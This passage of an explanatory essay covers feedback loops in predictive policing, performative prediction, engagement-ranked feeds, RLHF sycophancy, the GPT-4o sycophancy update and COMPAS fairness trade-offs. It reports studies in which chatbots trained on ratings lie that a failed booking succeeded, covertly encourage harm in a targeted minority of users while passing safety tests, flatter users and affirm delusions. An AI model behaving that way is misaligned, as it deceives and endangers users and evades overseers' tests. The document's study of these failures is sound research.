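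In Plainfield, New Jersey, officials said they had never used the software to direct patrols. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 forecasts for the city from 2018 and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. These rates are low partly because Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the relevant types. Even if each had matched a different forecast, the success rate would have been only 1.4%. A fairer measure, from The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), is the share of crimes that had been forecast, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. In 11 other departments, The Markup had found that arrest rates in the target areas were the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime that day.

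The clearest feedback loop in the Los Angeles review came from a programme called LASER and did not require machine learning. LASER ranked people as "chronic offenders" by adding up points, including one for each "quality police contact" in the previous two years. Officers received bulletins listing the people with the most points as offenders to seek out, so being on the list could lead to the contacts that kept a person on it. However, the Office of the Inspector General found that most people on the list had few or no contacts with police. The department proposed to drop contacts from the criteria.

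Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers where recent crimes cluster. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore using real crime records, and assumed that residents reported either 40% of crimes or none. Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol was generally fairer and more accurate over the period, but its bias grew faster. In some runs the loop sent too many police to White neighbourhoods, so which neighbourhoods get too many depends on the city and the starting records.

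The simulations show that the loop is possible, but the field studies do not show that it happened. None of the field studies tracked forecasts, patrols and records over several years in a department that acted on the forecasts.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

In the urn, patrols change only which crimes get into the records. A forecast can also change the event itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The paper gives a general theory of such cases. Call the model θ, and call the data that appear once people act on it D(θ). The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts a case Z. When the data shift, organisations usually retrain on the latest data:

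θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is *stable* if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model, because it already fits that data. A model is *optimal* if its loss on the data it produces is no higher than any other model's loss would be on the data that other model would produce.

One of the paper's examples, adapted here to a bank with invented numbers, shows the difference. Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers default if the bank forecasts 50%, and each ten-point rise in the forecast raises the default rate by two points. The bank forecasts 50% and observes 70%. It retrains, forecasts 70% and observes 74%. It then forecasts 74% and observes 74.8%, and eventually settles at 75%, where the forecast matches the outcome, so the model is stable and looks perfectly calibrated. The bank's latest data don't show that a lower forecast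 would lead to fewer defaults. It can see this only in its records from the earlier rounds, at 50% and 70%.

The optimal forecast is higher still, at 83.3%. It leads to a default rate of 76.7%, so it is almost seven percentage points too high. But its average squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 at the stable point, because outcomes are easier to predict the closer they are to certain. This forecast is best for the forecaster's score but may be worse for the borrowers.

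Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is how far the data move per unit change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, which sets how firmly the data determine a single best model, and β limits how fast the loss function's slope can change as the model or the data change. So retraining converges when people's reactions are weak compared with how firmly the data determine the model. In the bank's case, each round reduces the distance to the stable point to a fifth of what it was.

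If predictions change the data too much, retraining may never settle on a stable model. When a traffic app forecasts a clear road, for example, drivers can crowd onto it and cause a jam. The app may then forecast a jam, and drivers will avoid the road. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the data react only slightly and the loss function meets certain conditions. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart in other cases. They offer methods for finding the optimum directly, and in the bank example that optimum is the exaggerated forecast.

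### Models trained on the output of models

Language and image models now have a version of the same problem, because developers train them partly on web pages that contain text and images from earlier models. Researchers fear this could cause model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as a much larger error than a model would have after training on the same amount of natural data.

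When models learn from the output of earlier models, rare things tend to disappear first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one document in 1,000, and each generation of a model learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of those documents contains the phrase is 37%, and if none does, a model that only copies what it has seen can't bring it back. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) lists this loss of diversity alongside gradual drift and the amplification of a model's quirks, and notes that researchers are still working out when these effects occur in large-scale training.

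Fresh human data play the same role as residents' reports in the urn. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models learn only from synthetic data, but a high enough proportion of real data keeps training stable. Researchers disagree about what happens when developers keep all the old data and add synthetic data to it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites some work in which the error levels off and other work arguing that keeping the old data only delays collapse.

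### Learners that gain by changing their inputs

The bank that retrains never reaches the exaggerated forecast, because each round of training treats the latest data as fixed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when training would produce a learner that exploits its effect on the data. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. A present incentive is *hidden* if the training method would not teach the learner that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience, and *revealed* if it would.

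In one of their tests, a learner has to predict two random numbers that average zero, so it should always predict zero for both. The researchers built in a shortcut. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other varies less on the next round and becomes easier to predict. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not use the shortcut, because each update corrected only the current error.

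The researchers then trained many learners side by side, and at intervals replaced the worst fifth with slightly altered copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to predict more than 0.5, even though the measure of success had not changed. Those that happened to overshoot had easier problems later, so they scored better and were copied. In a related test, one common learning method took the equivalent shortcut in three of five runs without any copying.

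Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed long enough to benefit from its own influence. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in a simulated news recommender.

### A loop without a goal

The urn model has no objective for where patrols go. If the police give less weight to what patrols find, the feedback loop stops, and nothing in the model counteracts the fix. The pessimists fear a system that chooses its actions for their effect on the world and would try another way to achieve that effect if people blocked the first.

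The theory of performative prediction describes this difference as one between retraining a model and searching for the optimal one. Retraining fits the model to data as if they were fixed, even though the previous model helped to produce them. A search for the optimum takes the model's effect on the data into account, so it can lower the loss by changing the data. Predictive policing, as Ensign and colleagues model it, is a case of retraining. The learners that overshot had moved towards searching for the optimum. Selecting them by their later results was enough to cause this, though nobody had given them a goal of changing their inputs.

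Judged by shared mechanism, then, the police loop is a poor match for an agent that steers the world and a better match for an oversight failure. A department that checks its forecasts against its own records will find that they agree, because the forecasts helped decide what was recorded. The bank at 75% has the same problem. In both cases, without any deception, the system's error damages the evidence people would use to notice it.

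Greater capability can fix the simple loop if somebody collects the right data and has the model estimate the crime rate. A better model with only crime counts would still be stuck in the loop, but one that also has accurate patrol logs can divide crimes by visits to recover the true rates. Greater capability could make the steering kind worse. In the simulated recommender, the extra shift in users appeared only among learners that were more than 60% accurate. But by Krueger and colleagues' definition, capability alone does not reveal a hidden incentive. That takes a change in how developers train the system, which they may make for unrelated reasons.

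The idea that a system can gain by influencing its surroundings is older than the Oakland study. Krueger and colleagues trace such concerns to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, whose work belongs to the literature on instrumental convergence that the lethalities list takes for granted. Krueger's group knew of no earlier work on incentives that a new training method can reveal. That finding also came from the alignment side, since one of the group, Leike, was then a safety researcher at DeepMind. Lum, Isaac, Ensign and their colleagues contributed a worked case in which no person or machine needs to intend the outcome. The pessimists' argument doesn't depend on such loops, so even if they had never mentioned them, that wouldn't show they had failed to understand them.

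## Systems rewarded for clicks and approval

The hospital software ranked patients by the wrong measure, and the police forecasts helped produce the records used for later forecasts. A social media feed combines both problems. It ranks posts by how each user is likely to react, and those reactions become data for the next ranking. Chatbots work in a similar way when companies train them on users' ratings. In both cases the proxy is a person's response, and a system can get a better response by giving people what they want or by exploiting their weaknesses.

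### Facebook's points for reactions

Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking. An algorithm predicts whether a user will click on, share, comment on or linger over a post, and puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement first, counting some kinds of engagement more than others. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported from internal documents that in 2017 Facebook began to count an emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", as five likes.

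Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of reacting with an emoji. If an emoji counts as much as five likes, the photo scores 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.25. An infuriating news story has a 2% chance of a like and an 8% chance of an angry face, so it scores 0.02 + 5 × 0.08 = 0.42. The story ranks higher, although the user is about half as likely to respond to it.

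According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so signals a stronger emotional impression than a like. That is plausible, but a strong impression doesn't mean the user was glad to see the post.

In late 2017 Facebook's users were liking, commenting and resharing less than before. Rachel Metz of CNN Business, who saw internal documents, reports that the company responded with a new metric called "meaningful social interactions". It gave different numbers of points to likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and accounted for the relationships between the people involved. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the change in January 2018, writing that his product teams' goal would shift from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune (2018)). The head of the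 News Feed described the aim as less "consuming media in isolation" (Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*).

Facebook's data scientists later concluded that the new approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. In memos seen by The Wall Street Journal (2021), they blamed the heavy weight it gave to reshared posts, which were unusually likely to contain misinformation and violent content. Some European political parties told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. Nieman Lab describes a 2019 report that found the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns.

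The memos record employees' conclusions, and journalists chose which ones to publish. The extra weight on emojis predated the 2018 change, so it is hard to tell how much of the anger the change caused. But if the parties' account is right, the ranking formula changed what politicians offered voters, and their new posts then fed into the next round of ranking. This would be an adversarial form of Goodhart's law, with a feedback loop that includes people outside the company.

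### An audit of Twitter

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's feed gives users what they want. A defender of these feeds can say that it does, since someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking. At the time of the study, the algorithm used by Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

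In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. For comparison, the researchers took the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, rated the emotions in each, and answered whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the ratings ordinarily vary). They also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06, but wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. Twitter's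 own experiments had nevertheless found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted. Anger and hostility fell, but almost entirely because the new ranking dropped tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. What people say they want is therefore an imperfect proxy for healthier public debate, too. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to rank, and few of those may have been polite tweets from opponents.

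The audit was a snapshot, so it can't show whether the effects last. Milli and colleagues point to an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on polarisation after up to three months.

A more recent study of X suggests how such a feed might diverge from its users' values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 Americans about their values and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), posts from accounts they followed scored 0.30, while posts that the algorithm promoted scored −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), whose score was slightly positive in a replication.

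People liked and reposted posts that fit their values, but the posts they replied to fit much less well. X may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to a post to argue with it, the algorithm counts the reply as interest, and the feed then shows them more posts like it. They have not tested this loop directly, and their individual engagement data cover only 149 people.

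### How ratings train a chatbot

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then to imitate good example answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward.

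The best-known side effect is sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a slight bias among raters into a strong habit. In their idealised model,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

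Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to a correction in 60% of comparisons. If every agreeing answer earns one reward and every correction earns another, the usual formula for turning comparisons into rewards means that each unit of β, the strength of optimization, multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The model agrees 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 5. At β = 10 it agrees 94% of the time, even though raters preferred the correction in 40% of comparisons.

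Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases sycophancy when agreement with the user correlates with high reward among the original model's answers. This correlation was common in their experiments. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop the increase, but developers can apply it only to a bias they have already identified and can measure.

But human ratings don't explain all sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of fairly small models, saved at different stages of training. Even models that had only learned to predict text shifted towards a wrong answer if the question mentioned that somebody believed it. They shifted further when the belief was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source.

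Models mostly began giving in during conversations after further training. When a user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models trained only to predict text largely kept their answers. Every version with further training dropped its answer more often, including those trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. When the objection named an alternative, most of these models gave up their answer about as readily whether they had assigned it a large lead in probability or a small one.

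### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company acknowledges that users can favour more agreeable answers.

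Before the launch, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI went with the users' response over the testers' doubts and later called that decision "the wrong call".

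By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI's trials measure things like thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained to win approval will tend to do well in them. Police departments have the same problem when they check forecasts against their own records. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who enjoys being told to quit their job can give a thumbs-up that evening, but the rating won't show how they feel about it six months later.

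The episode was a specification failure, because the combined reward encouraged sycophancy, which OpenAI's guidelines discourage. It was also an oversight failure, and OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to hands-on testing.

### Learning which users to mislead

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced more extreme behaviour in simulations, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took a small model already trained to behave safely and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

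In one task the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, it often told them the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another task, people seeking therapy wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model came to encourage it.

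Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful advice. The model learned to identify those users and encourage them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model, because a test that samples ordinary conversations is unlikely to trigger the behaviour.

Two remedies had disappointing results. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned subtler ways to steer users away from booking.

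Other language models played the users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic, so the experiments don't show how often real products behave like this. But they show that ordinary training on ratings can teach a model to identify a vulnerable minority of users, even when nobody designed it to. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, training on users' feedback *revealed* an incentive to manipulate them.

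### Delusions among chatbot users

In 2025 journalists began to report that some people had developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, a phenomenon often called "AI psychosis". *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. About one time in three, a user who admitted to having violent thoughts got encouragement in reply.

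The study included these users because something had gone wrong, and it had no comparison group. The logs therefore can't show how common such conversations are or whether the chatbots caused the delusions. They do suggest a feedback loop within a single conversation, in which a user proposes a grand theory, the chatbot praises it, the user elaborates, and the chatbot then responds to text that already contains its own praise.

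Newer models do better, but unevenly. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from these real conversations to a range of models and had another model score each new reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. The rate of delusion-related behaviour was 50% for GPT-4o, 16% for GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, and 64% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate in the original replies was 86%, but the researchers had deliberately picked bad stretches of conversation, so GPT-4o's 50% is the fairer baseline for measuring OpenAI's progress.

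Most of these replays used at most 20 messages, and longer histories made the behaviour worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30% to 41%. A company that tests only short conversations will miss much of this behaviour.

### Points 18 and 20 of the lethalities list

Yudkowsky described the underlying problems in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. In point 20 of the lethalities list, he argues that human raters make systematic, predictable errors, so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns the errors too. The raters who choose agreement in 60% of comparisons show this kind of error. Shapira and colleagues add to this by explaining how much training magnifies such an error and when it does not.

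Yudkowsky argues in point 18 that a reward given by people isn't a reliable sign that a system acted well, because the system can also earn it by deceiving, corrupting or replacing them. The model that confirmed failed bookings earned good ratings by deceiving its users, but no system in these studies replaced anyone. Yudkowsky's conclusion that a powerful system trained this way would kill people needs further premises about what such a system could do and what goals it would have.

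The pessimists' writing therefore did include the general mechanism. Facebook's data scientists had documented a real case before the list appeared, and newspapers reported it in 2021. But the idea was older, since Amodei and colleagues had described it in 2016 with their example of a robot that hides messes.

The two points concern a system and the people who reward it, so they leave out some of what research on feeds and chatbots found. On Facebook, political parties changed their policies in response to the ranking, although they had not rated anything. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep a faulty proxy. Milli and colleagues note that advertising gives platforms an incentive to keep people online longer, even if those people would rather see something else. The two points also do not cover whose ratings should count.

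### Why the pessimists cite chatbot-linked psychosis

The pessimists discuss these cases in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, from the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the harm to users tragic but say their argument doesn't treat it as a small harm that could grow into a larger one. After all, they write, chatbots have also done substantial good, such as helping with medical diagnoses.

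The pessimists give two other reasons for citing the cases. One is that ignorance does not seem to be the cause, since ChatGPT will readily explain that flattering someone on the edge of psychosis is dangerous, and then flatter such a person. They compare it to a man who treats his friends this way, and argue that nobody should give him great power, even if his friends were already vulnerable and he is kind to everyone else. The other reason is that the behaviour continued for months while the companies were trying to stop it.

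The criterion of knowing better does identify a new kind of failure. A chatbot can state the rule it breaks, while the hospital software contained no statement that cost was a bad measure of need. The models that dropped high-probability answers when a user objected are a more precise example of this failure.

The pessimists' explanation is less well supported. They say the root issue is that "you don't get what you train for", meaning that training produces drives that only loosely resemble its target. But in April 2025 OpenAI had included users' approval in the reward, and it got a model that many users approved of, so the failure was in the choice of reward, which is a problem of outer alignment. The model could also state the rule against flattery because its training text contained such rules, even though its reward favoured breaking them.

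Better evidence for the pessimists' claim would be a model that became sycophantic under a reward that did not favour sycophancy. The text-prediction models that Yao and colleagues tested come closest, because nobody had rewarded them for pleasing people. But people often defer to professors in writing, so a model could learn deference just by predicting text well.

The strong form of the claim that developers can't stop the behaviour has not held up well. The pessimists' own page, written in August 2025, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-5 had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6% in targeted tests. GPT-5.4's result on the replayed conversations is also evidence against the claim. OpenAI also wrote that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, so a company that leaves some of it in place may lack the motive to remove it rather than the ability.

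The pessimists wrote that companies would probably find ways to reduce the problem, but that patches would only hide its source, and they predicted a game of whack-a-mole. Improvement therefore doesn't refute them, but they also can't treat persistence as strong evidence for their view. A better test is whether suppressed behaviour returns in another form, as it did in the booking experiment, when subtle discouragement replaced false confirmations. Newer chatbots' weakness in long conversations also fits the prediction, but neither result shows that the cause is an alien drive rather than a reward that still favours approval.

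*DelusionEval* found no reliable link between delusion-related behaviour and a model's size, release date or use of step-by-step reasoning. Among OpenAI's models, the rate of this behaviour rose from 32% for GPT-4 Turbo to 50% for GPT-4o, then fell to 16% for GPT-5.4. So far, what developers reward and test for seems to matter more than capability. But if approval remains the reward, a more capable model should be better at predicting what each user wants to hear. The small model in the therapy experiment could already pick out the 2% of users who would reward bad advice.

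## Conflicts of value that better prediction cannot settle

The people who rate a chatbot's answers often disagree, so a company that trains on their ratings is also choosing whose approval counts, even if nobody there realizes it. This is a value conflict, meaning a disagreement about what a system should do that more accurate prediction cannot resolve. Researchers worked out the clearest case in 2016 and 2017, during a dispute over COMPAS, a tool courts used to predict reoffending.

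### What ProPublica and the vendor measured

COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with public records of their arrests over the next two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk and a new arrest as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
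|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share scored higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share scored low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The vendor, Northpointe, considered the tool unbiased because, as the last row shows, a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race. According to ProPublica, Northpointe said that the figures on wrong predictions were of "no practical use to a practitioner" and that unequal error rates arise naturally when groups' scores are distributed differently.

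Northpointe and ProPublica both had their numbers right. Northpointe measured how often a given score turns out to be correct, which is what a judge reading the score wants to know. ProPublica measured how likely the tool is to label someone dangerous who is not going to reoffend, which matters more to a defendant in that position. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system like this might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

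*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affected the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended, but it had little effect on the error rates that ProPublica had criticized.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two complaints are connected by a simple identity. It has four terms:

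- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend and the tool flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

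FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 70% of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.7), and it misses 30% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.3). In group A, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 350 of them and 150 others, which is 30% of the 500 who do not reoffend. In group B, 200 people reoffend. The tool flags 140 of them and 60 others, which is 7.5% of the 800 who do not reoffend. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, although the tool's PPV and FNR are the same in both.

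The court could require the same false positive rate for both groups, but the groups would then differ on another measure. If the tool lowered group A's rate to 7.5% and the same share of the people it flagged still reoffended, it would miss 82.5% of that group's reoffenders. If it raised group B's rate to 30% and still missed the same share of that group's reoffenders, only 37% of the people it flagged in group B would reoffend, so a judge could no longer read the label the same way for both groups.

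In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS's false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for White defendants. The same identity splits that ratio into three factors that multiply together. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of White ones, which contributes 1.38, and its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants contributes 0.85, which narrows the gap. The base rates explain much of the gap but not all. Those rates count arrests, so they partly reflect where the police look.

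Chouldechova also considered how the gap would affect sentences. If a high-risk label always added 12 months, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 5.4 extra months, compared with 2.8 for comparable White defendants. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help. There, with the same error rates, Black defendants would get unneeded help more often, so the error rates alone don't show who is worse off.

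Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in either group who get a score of 30%, 30% reoffend.
- *Balance for the positive class*: reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

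A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2, and both groups have the same average score *x* for reoffenders and *y* for everyone else, then 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5 and 0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 0.2. The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction.

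Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only in situations close to one of the two exceptions. The result does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks by hand.

### What greater accuracy would settle

Perfect prediction is one of the exceptions, and Elzayn and Goldin (2026) show in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* that even imperfect improvements in prediction help. They add up the violations of the three conditions, weighted by how many people each affects and how far the groups overlap. If the outcome is yes-or-no and the scores are correct on average across the whole population, this total equals the mean squared error of the predictions multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the outcome falls on the two groups. Halving the error therefore halves the total. In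 their experiments, many fairness corrections mostly traded one violation for another, and corrections that made predictions less accurate tended to increase the total.

The COMPAS dispute would shrink if the tool improved. But ProPublica found that COMPAS was right only 61% of the time, and whether someone reoffends depends partly on things that have not happened yet, such as whether they find a job. Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that a rule can equalise both the error rates and the positive predictive value if people adjust their behaviour in response to it.

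However, a court with an accurate probability must still decide how to act on it. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging someone. At 2.6, a court that wants to minimise total harm should flag everyone whose risk is above 28%. At 15, it should flag everyone above 6%. A defendant with a risk of exactly 20% would be flagged under the second estimate but not the first, and a better forecast would not settle which estimate is right.

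### The voting rule inside a reward model

Companies make a similar but less visible choice when they train language models on human ratings. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% did not define values and 91% did not specify whose values they meant. One exception was a 2022 OpenAI paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues on training GPT-3 to follow instructions. It acknowledged that the method aligned the model with the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

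The sample of papers ends in 2024, so it misses newer work on plural values. But Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, found something similar in 281 language-processing papers from 2022 to 2025. They labelled what each paper was trying to align a system to do, and the most common label was "underspecified", although they worked only from titles and abstracts.

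Developers who pool the ratings of people who disagree are in effect holding a vote, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls "the hidden ballot in the loss function". Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited ratings and a reward model free to give any answer any score, the usual training method ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure named after an 18th-century voting system. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to one of the alternatives.

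Suppose raters compare three answers, A, B and C, to a question about abortion. Sixty per cent like A best, then B, then C. The other 40% like B best, then C, then A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons, whether against B or C. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so it gets the highest reward although most raters think A is better.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that many developers first replace the ratings of each pair of answers with the majority's preference, treating the minority's votes as noise. This amounts to using a different voting system, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head comparisons they win. A wins both of its comparisons, so it now gets the highest reward, and the model's answer on abortion changes.

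Some people defend the Borda count because it favours answers that most people can accept over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. But its result depends on which alternatives are in the data. If the developers drop C, which nobody ranks first, A beats B by 60% to 40%. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so how often a model rephrases an answer can affect which one wins.

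Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% who prefer A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls from 70% to 40% and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

A comparison also doesn't record how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. They each lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions it, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant benefits users by 3.2 units on average, yet 80% of comparisons would favor leaving it out.

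In the idealised model that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia used for sycophancy, each unit of training pressure β would then multiply the odds of leaving out the grant by four. A chatbot that initially mentioned the grant half the time would do so 20% of the time at β = 1 and less than 2% at β = 3. More ratings of the same kind would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

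### What social choice theory rules out

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into a group decision. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved its most famous result in 1951. No method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can always do all of the following: respect a unanimous preference, rank any two options using only people's views of those two, and avoid letting one person dictate the result. The Borda count fails the second requirement, as the effect of dropping C shows. Majority votes on each pair can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

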